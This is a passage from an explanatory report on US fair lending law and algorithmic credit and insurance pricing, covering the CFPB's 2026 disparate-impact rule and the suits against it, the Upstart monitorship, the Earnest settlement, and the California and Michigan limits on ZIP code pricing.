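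Lenders that offer credit cards, car loans and personal loans therefore usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. They call this proxy analysis, but "proxy" here means an estimate that fills in for missing data in an audit. The estimate is not used to decide who gets a loan.

Several supporters of the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue using proxy analysis. The agency refused to add anything to the regulation. It wrote that any useful answer would probably be "too nuanced and detailed" to include, and that it had no authority to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. The rule therefore neither prohibits proxy analysis nor protects lenders that use it.

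Elsewhere in the same document, the CFPB predicted that lenders would continue to evaluate their policies to comply with fair lending laws, which assumes that such evaluation is permitted. But it also objected that disparate-impact liability compels lenders to examine outcomes by race and perhaps change them, and argued that this could lead to unconstitutional racial balancing. These passages most likely mean that measuring a racial gap in outcomes carries little risk, while changing a model because of the gap could invite a disparate-treatment claim.

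The National Fair Housing Alliance cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders may stop looking for unequal effects because they fear the CFPB will treat any correction as discrimination. Two of its fellow plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis and say they have already lost work because of the rule. Both have a financial interest, but their claim is consistent with the CFPB's own prediction that lenders would spend less on testing.

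Regulation B makes the results of a lender's self-test privileged if the lender corrects the likely violations it finds. This privilege does not cover an analysis of existing loan files, so a lender that estimates the race of its past applicants may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit against it.

### The argument over the statute

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Its closest precedent is a 2015 case about the Fair Housing Act, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to people's state of mind, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act's text qualified, since it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and a home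 can become unavailable whatever the owner intended.

The CFPB argues that the credit statute contains no phrase of this kind. The statute forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race or another protected attribute. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs* to describe barriers that an employer had not necessarily intended. The CFPB answers that the Court used the phrase interchangeably with "because of" in that case. "On the basis of" seems too ordinary a phrase to settle the matter.

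Opponents of the rule have a better textual argument. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans does not mention consequences either. It forbids lenders to discriminate "because of" race, much as the credit statute does, yet the Supreme Court said in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact.

The CFPB attributes this to the surrounding provisions. The same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected attributes. An appraiser who did this would not be discriminating intentionally, so the exemption would be pointless unless the law also covered unintentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions would have a purpose even if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. For example, lenders would still need the one that lets them use age in a scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes that the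 Court explained little about its view of the home-loan section, so it is hard to know how much the appraisers' exemption mattered.

Another dispute concerns the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Opponents of the rule infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB replies that the phrase may only distinguish degrees of intent. The inference is also weak because a lender can break other parts of the Act by accident, for instance by forgetting to send a refusal notice, and Congress could have had such mistakes in mind.

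The legislative history supports the rule's opponents. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters object that Congress had chosen the key wording two years earlier, but Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so the report accompanied the text now in force. The CFPB's main answer is that a committee report is not law and cannot add words that Congress left out.

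Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance treats this as approval of the effects test. The CFPB thinks that a failure to amend a law is weak evidence of what the law means. It also points out that by the time Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, nine federal appeals courts had ruled that it covered disparate impact. Only two have ruled that ECOA does, without analysing its text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the question.

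The sides also disagree about how the effects test worked in practice. The CFPB fears that it led lenders to balance outcomes by race and deterred them from trying new policies. The National Fair Housing Alliance responds that the agency found no example of racial balancing in five decades. It says that lenders changed their policies in response to the test, such as those on non-taxable income and criminal records, and that such changes remove barriers for every applicant. It also quotes a trade group whose members include the financial technology companies Block, Chime and Upstart as calling disparate impact part of a "pro-innovation framework".

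Judges will decide the question for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. The ruling weakens the authority of both the 2026 rule and the fifty years of regulation before it. The outcome probably depends on how much weight judges give to the history, and the current Supreme Court gives priority to the statute's text.

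### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community lending group Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB ignored important comments and failed to analyse the costs properly, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, is serving unlawfully. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged.

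The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have operated under it since July. Both sides have agreed to seek a ruling without a trial, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. The plaintiffs' opening motion was due on 29 September and the CFPB's response on 10 November. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. According to the blog, the loser will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

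A second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lawyers from the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent them. The plaintiffs also want to overturn the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special lending programmes. The case is still at an early stage.

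Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may not be liable for what they did before the ruling. The Act protects a lender that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A bank that adds ZIP codes to its credit card model in 2026 could therefore have a defence against claims about that period.

### Mortgages and state law

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. A bank that uses ZIP code to approve mortgages can therefore face a disparate impact claim, but the same claim about car loans would fail under the new Regulation B. These claims are hard to prove, however, because the Supreme Court in the 2015 case required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity and warned against relying on statistical gaps alone.

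In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. The NCLC points out that such claims would remain available, because the Supreme Court based them on the statute. Repeal would leave courts to work out the burdens of proof without HUD's guidance.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main alternative is state law. Every state except Mississippi has at least one credit discrimination statute, according to the NCLC, but not all of them cover disparate impact. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that state law may forbid unequal effects. Massachusetts had already used its state law in a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted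 a rule that sets out how disparate-impact claims, including those about lending, work under its discrimination law. Mortgage bankers have challenged the rule.

A nationwide lender may therefore have to meet several standards. It could use one model everywhere and test it against the strictest state law, or drop a disputed variable only in states that might object. Either way, a borrower's protection against an unintended proxy now depends partly on where they live and what they want to buy.

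### The retreat of federal enforcement

Even where the law still allows disparate-impact claims, federal agencies have largely stopped looking for them. In 1994 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and six other federal bodies jointly accepted that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered disparate impact. That consensus ended in April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

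The order required the FTC, the CFPB and other agencies to review any pending cases that relied on the theory. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop testing for disparate impact and removed it from their fair lending handbook.

This matters in practice because applicants rarely have the evidence to bring a case themselves. A rejected applicant cannot see the bank's model or other applicants' results, but an examiner can demand both. Without examinations, enforcement depends mostly on state attorneys general and on private groups that can afford statistical experts.

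### Reasons for refusal

The CFPB left Regulation B's adverse action notice requirement unchanged. A lender that refuses an application must send a notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must be the principal ones and must relate to factors the lender actually considered. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

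Even a simple scorecard can produce more than one correct list of reasons. In the earlier example, every applicant starts with 520 points. If the pass mark is 600, an applicant with one missed payment, 80 per cent of the card limit in use and a five-year-old account falls short with 560. To identify the reasons, the commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants.

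| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Share of card limit in use | 0 | 25 | 22 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 22 | 25 |

The main reason is card use under the first method and the missed payment under the second, with the applicant falling 25 points short in each case. Both notices would be lawful, but they suggest different priorities to an applicant who wants to reapply.

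A complex model has no points to compare, so the lender has to calculate how much each input contributed, often with Shapley values. Which version of Shapley values the lender uses matters legally. In the earlier example of northern and southern drivers, one version attributed half of a price difference to renting, although the model did not use renting. A lender that listed such a factor in a refusal notice would be giving a false reason.

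In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by citing its algorithm's complexity, and must not use a model if it cannot give accurate reasons for the model's decisions. Lenders could use post-hoc explanations only if they could check that these were accurate. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB added that ticking the closest reason on the agency's sample form is not enough if the real reason is different. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop should not just write "purchasing history".

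The CFPB's circulars interpret Regulation B and do not create separate duties. The Act requires lenders to give specific reasons, so that requirement would still apply if the CFPB withdrew the circulars. The requirement does not ban complex models, and a lender may use one made of hundreds of decision trees if it can reliably identify which inputs led to a refusal.

Notices are much less useful for finding proxies. If ZIP code was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it, which could alert an applicant or a lawyer. But the lender does not have to explain why ZIP code counted against the applicant or mention that it tracks race. A proxy made of dozens of inputs might never appear in a notice, because each input could contribute too little to be a principal reason.

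## Upstart and Earnest: lenders that scored applicants by their college

Young borrowers often have short credit histories, so some lenders have also scored them on their education. Unlike an applicant's own degree and subject, a college's average test scores, graduate earnings or loan default rate describe everyone who studied there. Such college-level variables can act as proxies for race because American colleges differ greatly in racial make-up. About 90 per cent of students at Howard University are Black, compared with 6 per cent at New York University (NYU), according to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020), an advocacy group. Upstart and Earnest both faced challenges over their use of college-level variables. Upstart let an outside monitor test its model, and Earnest settled with the attorney general of Massachusetts.

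### Why a college's average can stand in for race

The US Department of Education calculates a cohort default rate for each college, the rate at which its former students default on their loans. Suppose that graduates whose families can help with repayments default at a rate of 4 per cent and all others at 12 per cent, whatever college they attended. If 75 per cent of graduates have such help at a mostly white college and 25 per cent have it at a mostly Black college, the colleges' default rates will be 6 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. A lender that scores applicants by these rates will treat everyone from the second college as a 10 per cent risk, including the quarter whose own risk is 4 per cent.

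In this example, the college stands in for family wealth. It would predict default equally well among graduates of a single race, so Prince and Schwarcz would call the racial effect unequal impact. The college would be a proxy for race in their sense if, for example, employers discriminated against Black graduates of every college, making it harder for them to repay. A lender cannot tell these two situations apart from the colleges' default rates.

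In 2007 New York's attorney general found that one large lender charged similar borrowers from different colleges interest rates that differed by up to 6 per cent. In 2012 the CFPB concluded that lenders' use of the cohort default rate could raise costs disproportionately for minority borrowers. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) recounts that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later took action against Sallie Mae Bank for using the rate.

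### Identical applicants from three colleges

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, stating that it had no present intention of acting against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* (2019). The Student Borrower Protection Center objected that this comparison did not isolate the effect of education data. Better terms for most applicants also do not rule out higher prices for Howard graduates than for similar NYU graduates.

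The group tested for such a difference by posing as a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a bachelor's degree, a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings, who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. It submitted dozens of applications and changed only the college, according to KPBS (2020), a public broadcaster. These were three of the offers for a five-year loan:

| College | Annual rate, including fee | Fee | Total repayments |
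|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. Because the fee comes out of the loan, the Howard graduate would also receive $729 less to pay off old debt. To receive the same amount, the Howard graduate would have to repay about $4,700 more than the NYU graduate. On a three-year loan, the difference in repayments was only $583.

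Since nothing else varied, the college must have changed the price, but the test does not show why. Howard and NYU differ in more than their students' race, and the Student Borrower Protection Center published Upstart's offers for only three colleges, though it said its other results were consistent. A stronger test would have compared Howard with mostly white colleges whose graduates earn similar amounts. Upstart disputed the findings, and the monitor later took no position on them.

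In July 2020 the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, wrote to Upstart, saying that its algorithm probably violated fair lending law. That December all three agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor's statistical advisers included BLDS, which later joined the lawsuit against the CFPB's 2026 rule.

By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores. Senator Warren's office had warned that minority students are concentrated in colleges where these scores are lower. Upstart instead grouped colleges by their graduates' earnings, which it adjusted for minority-serving institutions. It defined these as colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the adjustment.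 Suppose graduates of minority-serving institutions earn $45,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $60,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $54,000 is 20 per cent above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $72,000.

This makes the two sets of colleges equal on average, much as adjusting men's and women's ages did in the insurance simulation. But it only helps graduates of colleges above the threshold. Howard would qualify, but New Mexico State, where about 59 per cent of students are Hispanic, apparently would not.

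### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax worked with estimates of applicants' race, which it considered too unreliable to report results for Native American and multiracial applicants.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 48 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white ones, the ratio is 0.80. The firm treated a ratio below 0.90 as requiring a search for a better model. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three quarters it examined in 2021 and 2022, but the firm kept the exact figures confidential. Women also had lower approval rates than their comparison group, as did Hispanic applicants in 2022, but their ratios stayed above 0.90. No gap in interest rates exceeded the firm's threshold.

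These ratios are not adjusted for credit risk. Relman Colfax stressed that they do not prove a violation and that such gaps are not unusual in credit models. In a statement to National Mortgage News, Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

A lender with a low approval ratio can still treat the borrowers it approves favourably. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans from an unnamed online platform. The lender earned 7.7 per cent a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, although it had aimed for relatively high returns from Black borrowers. The researchers trained their own model on the lender's inputs, which exclude race, and found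 that it underestimated Black borrowers' risk. They could correct the error by adding race and gender to the model, but the law forbids using them. The profit figures cover only people who received loans, so they cannot show whether the lender wrongly refused others.

Relman Colfax also looked for close proxies, meaning variables that predict default solely or largely because they track a protected attribute. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. However, a variable that predicts default only partly because it tracks race could pass this test and still meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The method also could not examine the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms internally, so Relman Colfax suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one.

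The monitor's final report does not separately estimate how much the college variable contributed to the approval gap, so the original complaint about Howard graduates remains unresolved.

### How a search for alternatives works

The last step of the effects test concerns less discriminatory alternatives, which often exist because many different models predict default almost equally well. For example, applicants' salaries and the average earnings of graduates of their college carry overlapping information. If a lender removes one, the model can partly compensate with the other, but the change may affect racial groups differently.

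An analyst trains many versions of the model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and changing settings such as the depth of the decision trees. The analyst then tests each version on loans that it has not seen, and compares prediction errors and approval rates. Suppose the search produces these results, with 1,000 applicants from each group:

| Model | Prediction error | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
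|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |
| A | 503 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| B | 508 | 595 | 540 | 0.91 |
| C | 520 | 590 | 560 | 0.95 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will keep the original model. One that lets the error rise by 1 per cent will choose A, and one that allows 2 per cent will choose B. Model C has the smallest gap, but its error is 4 per cent higher than the original's. The analyst uses race only to compare the finished models, none of which uses it to score applicants.

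At Upstart, Relman Colfax ran a more elaborate search of this kind. It set out to exclude any model that would create a large new gap for another protected group or predict risk much less accurately for one. The results are in the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), which concentrates on two candidates:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
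|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would gain from either alternative, at least at first. Its partners would bear the losses and might then invest elsewhere. But the profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions are correct. If an alternative approves someone the original rates as too risky, the estimates count the loan as bad even if the borrower would have repaid. Model 2 predicted default as well as the original did. Its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment, which also reduces investors' returns.

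Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the original model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax instead advised Upstart to apply the same method to later versions. The monitor did not check whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups than for others.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and its monitor never agreed on when an alternative is accurate enough. Both accepted that measured accuracy varies from one batch of loans to the next. They disagreed about how to allow for this. Suppose an analyst tests two models on the same five batches and records these errors:

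| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 520 | 480 | 510 | 490 | 500 |
| Alternative | 505 | 524 | 485 | 516 | 495 | 505 |

The original's average has a standard error of about 7 points, because some batches are harder to predict than others. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative, since its average is within 7 points of the original's. Upstart would compare the models batch by batch and find that the alternative does worse every time, by 4 to 6 points, which is very unlikely to be chance.

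Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate because it removes the variation between batches. But a real difference in accuracy can be too small to matter. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it launched the original model, so it could hardly reject an alternative that was likely to perform within the same range.

The monitor's rule has its own weakness, because the standard error measures noise in the test, not the harm a mistake would do. For Upstart's model it was 10 points with five batches, but would have been about 5 with fifteen. A lender could therefore justify a stricter limit just by testing more. A tolerance fixed in advance, like the one in the Illinois insurance audit, would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose the number.

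The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It argued that because it depends on outside investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, a tolerance that suits a traditional bank might not suit Upstart. In its own announcement, Upstart said the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models".

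Relman Colfax replied that developers tune the original model to do well on the chosen accuracy measure, so alternatives usually score a little worse. The firm said that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy would therefore rarely, if ever, adopt one, and that the lender's testing could become "window-dressing". It acknowledged that a court might still side with Upstart, and said it knew of no case that had decided a comparable question.

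Upstart also developed its own search method, which uses a second model to detect racial gaps and adjust the first model to reduce them. Upstart reported that this could bring substantial improvements, but Relman Colfax did not check the results. Upstart planned to use the method when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, or when the model overestimated a protected group's risk and the gap was large. In other cases with a ratio between 0.80 and 0.90, it would keep using a more traditional search.

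### Whether the differences last

A small advantage in accuracy may disappear once a lender starts using a model, because applicants and the economy change. Relman Colfax tested this by training two simplified models on Upstart loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's on other loans from the same period. Its error was 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it did better than the other model in two of the five batches.

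This suggests that lenders can overestimate what an alternative will cost them, but it is one experiment on one quarter's loans. Relman Colfax had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative model benefited from some information about the test period. The data also include only people whom Upstart had approved.

The experiment measured accuracy in the later period but not the approval gap, which could also change. If an analyst compares 1,000 models that all have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.01, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.83. On new applicants, that model's ratio will be about 0.80. Real candidate models resemble one another, so the overstatement would usually be smaller. An analyst can guard against it by choosing a model on one set of applicants and measuring its gap on another.

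### What lenders actually do

Few lenders search as thoroughly as Upstart's monitor did. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the non-profit Upturn and several other institutions, reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists who work on fair lending. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team, but methods varied widely.

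Most interviewees relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which an analyst removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap shrinks. This works poorly when inputs overlap. A few lenders trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that lost no more than 1 or 2 per cent in performance. A former regulator described other companies as "0 change", meaning they accepted no loss in performance. One lawyer's employer often skipped testing ordinary models because it was confident it could justify standard credit inputs.

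One interviewee pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, yet refuse to accept the same loss to reduce a racial gap, which seems inconsistent. Business executives usually make the final decision and can overrule the fair lending team.

Many lenders also keep racial data away from the people who build models, for fear of disparate treatment claims. At some firms the builders may not see the test results, and one engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another company gave its developers a tool that estimates racial gaps but limited how often they could use it, since someone who ran it 150 times might work out the underlying racial data.

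The interviewees cared more about government examinations than about private lawsuits, and several doubted that lenders would do this work without legal pressure. Black and colleagues spoke to them before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders' practices may have weakened since. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators.

### The Massachusetts case against Earnest

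In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that took the place of a lawsuit, sets out the terms and allegations. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and no court ruled on them.

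The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, for which staff chose inputs and weights they expected to predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college. This input allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, but the settlement includes no figures on the size of the effect.

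Until 2018, employees could also override the model, for example to offer a lower rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the attorney general, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have reproduced the old college penalty through other inputs, even without the default rate.

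Until June 2023, Earnest also used a "knockout rule" to reject applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders) before assessing whether they could repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists national origin as a protected attribute, but not immigration status. The attorney general alleged that the rule risked unequal outcomes by national origin.

Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received any, according to the attorney general.

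The alleged defects in Earnest's refusal notices arose from how it chose the reasons. Employees picked them from a drop-down menu that at times left out education variables, including the cohort default rate, the college's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, they picked another, so an applicant who lost points because of their college might have received a notice that gave a different reason. Earnest also used software to generate reasons, but sometimes it failed to produce a specific one, and an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

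Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year and after significant changes, keep records of decisions for four years, and report to the attorney general. It must end the immigration rule and check that the reasons in each refusal notice are accurate. It must also adopt "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models" for lending decisions.

That last requirement is unusual, since American regulators generally do not prescribe a type of model. It appears among the terms on refusal notices, where a readable model would help most. It would not have prevented the alleged discrimination by college, because Earnest's staff could already see how many points the cohort default rate carried in the scorecard. They would have needed to compare results by race to learn whom it affected.

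The attorney general relied on both federal credit law and the state's consumer protection law. The federal argument about the cohort default rate would be harder to make since the CFPB's 2026 rule, but the state-law argument does not depend on Regulation B.

Earnest may no longer use the cohort default rate or the college's rank in any model. Unlike Upstart's monitor, the attorney general did not specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up for a smaller racial gap. The ban is easier to enforce than such a standard, but it covers only two variables. Earnest could still group colleges by their graduates' earnings, as Upstart does, and recover some of the same information.

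## California and Michigan: laws that restrict the ZIP code itself

The Massachusetts settlement barred a single lender from using two variables. Michigan has banned all car insurers from setting prices by ZIP code, and California limits how much a driver's location may affect the premium. Supporters say a rule about inputs is simple, officials can check it by reading an insurer's filing, and nobody has to collect data on race. Opponents say other variables will reproduce the effect of the restricted one, drivers in low-risk areas will pay more, and insurers may leave the state.

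### Proposition 103

California voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Its text (reproduced by FindLaw) bases car insurance premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may use another factor only if the state's insurance commissioner has adopted it by regulation and it has a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Using any other criterion counts as unfair discrimination, so an insurer that loses one variable cannot replace it with one the commissioner has not adopted. The commissioner can also remove factors added by regulation. The California Department of Insurance (2019) proposed removing gender because drivers have no control over it.

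For years the order of importance did little to limit the use of location. In December 2000 a state appeals court allowed insurers to give ZIP codes significant weight, reasoning that territory predicts losses better than any other single factor (Insurance Journal, 2001). The state's supreme court let the ruling stand. The advocacy group Consumers Union then compared three large insurers' premiums for a woman who had driven for 22 years without an accident or ticket, changing only her ZIP code. It found that she would pay more in Black and Latino neighbourhoods (Insurance Journal, 2005). The state amended its rules in 2006.

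### How California limits the weight of location

In the first of two required steps, insurers must analyse the factors one at a time under Section 2632.7 of the California Code of Regulations, starting with the three mandatory factors and ending with location. Each factor can explain only the differences in cost that earlier factors have left unexplained.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers live in a city, where they cost $600 a year each, and half live in the country, where they cost $400. Driving experience does not affect these costs, but 70 per cent of city drivers are inexperienced, compared with 30 per cent of country drivers. Inexperienced drivers therefore cost $540 on average and experienced ones $460. Because the insurer analyses experience before location, it adds $40 for inexperienced drivers and subtracts $40 for experienced ones. These adjustments account for $32 of the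 $200 difference between city and country, leaving $168 for location. Inexperienced drivers in the country therefore pay part of the cost of city driving.

In the second step, the insurer calculates how much each factor matters. *Section 2632.8* of the California Code of Regulations defines a factor's weight as

weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B

where Rᵢ is the price adjustment for category i, R is the average adjustment, Eᵢ is the share of insured cars in the category and B is the base rate. The weight is the average amount by which the factor moves a premium up or down. The three mandatory factors must have the largest weights, in the order that voters approved, and each optional factor must weigh less than years of experience.

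In the example, experience has a weight of $40 and location has a weight of $84. The insurer can comply by shrinking its location adjustments until their weight is below $40, which cuts the location gap from $168 to less than $80. City drivers then pay at most $112 more than country drivers on average, although they cost the insurer $200 more. The insurer can also comply by raising the weight of experience, which makes inexperienced drivers pay more.

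The limit is looser than it appears because location can count as two factors, claim frequency and average claim size, which the rules rank separately. If each accounted for half of the $168 gap, each would have a weight of $42. The insurer would need to reduce each weight to just under $40, which would still allow a combined gap of almost $160.

The weight is also an average over all drivers, so it does not cap what people in a small area pay. If claims data supported it, an insurer could charge $880 to 5 per cent of its customers and $480 to everyone else, and the weight would be only $38.

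California insurers can still use ZIP codes by grouping those with similar claims into bands. ZIP codes in the same band need not be neighbours. The California Department of Insurance's *California Private Passenger Auto Frequency and Severity Bands Manual* (2008) provides twenty bands, each with roughly the same number of insured cars. Where a ZIP code has few cars, the manual blends its claims record with that of a larger surrounding area. For the frequency of injury claims, the two records get equal weight when the ZIP code has 7,000 car-years of data.

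These rules shrink the effect of location whether it comes from heavy traffic or from who lives there. In the town with two postcodes, the $120 gap came entirely from group membership and would weigh $60. If experience weighed $40, the insurer would have to cut the gap below $80. The discrimination-free formula would remove the whole gap, but it requires data on group membership.

In its 2017 audit, ProPublica found starker price gaps in Illinois than in California, which is consistent with California's rules helping to reduce them. But the two states also differ in how they approve rates and in where people live, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Proposition 103.

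### Michigan's ban and its exception

Michigan's legislature took a different approach in 2019, when the state had the highest car insurance prices in the country. *The Insurance Code of 1956*, as amended that year, forbids car insurers to base rates on sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, credit score or "the postal zone in which the insured resides". The next subsection allows "automobile insurance risks" to be "grouped by territory". Insurers may also use factors the law does not list if these reflect expected losses or expenses and fit the law's purposes.

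A ZIP code is a set of addresses that the US Postal Service groups together for delivering mail. A rating territory can be a county, a square on a grid or a shape that the company has drawn itself. Michigan therefore banned one way of drawing the map. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024), by a non-profit news organisation, and The Markup's accompanying article, written with Outlier Media, describe how the state's seven largest car insurers responded:

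| Insurer | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate | ZIP codes | 78,015 squares, about a mile wide |
| State Farm | ZIP codes | about 176,700 grid squares |
| Auto Club | counties | census tracts, averaging 4,000 residents |
| Citizens | census block groups | census block groups |
| Liberty Mutual | ZIP codes | 83 counties |
| Auto-Owners | ZIP codes | 4,205 custom areas |
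| Progressive | ZIP codes | custom map |

Michigan has nearly a thousand ZIP codes, so most of these companies ended up with finer maps than the ZIP code maps the law had stopped them from using. Allstate calculated the rates for its squares from its old ZIP code rates to avoid large changes for customers. Of its price jumps of at least 10 per cent between neighbouring squares, 84 per cent fell along the Census Bureau's approximate ZIP code boundaries.

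Some legislators had foreseen the problem, but in May 2019 the Michigan House rejected an amendment that would have banned geographic pricing for some types of coverage. A later bill would have forbidden insurers to group drivers by territory at all (Michigan Legislature, 2019), but the exception is still in the law.

### Prices in Michigan after the reform

The Markup's reporters took each insurer's base rates and location factors from filings made in 2022 and 2023. They divided the resulting figure for each territory by the figure for the company's median territory, which separates the effect of an address from other facts about the driver. They could match five of the seven companies' maps to census data. On average, 64 per cent of Black residents lived in the most expensive fifth of a company's territories. At State Farm, location raised prices about 40 per cent more just south of 8 Mile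 Road, Detroit's northern boundary, than just north of it.

Only Allstate's and Liberty Mutual's filings were clear enough to compare with those from before the reform. The table shows the percentage of residents who lived in the most expensive fifth of each company's territories.

| | Black residents | White residents | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate, before | 67 | 19 | about 25 |
| Allstate, after | 69 | 28 | 34 |
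| Liberty Mutual, before | 74 | 26 | 34 |
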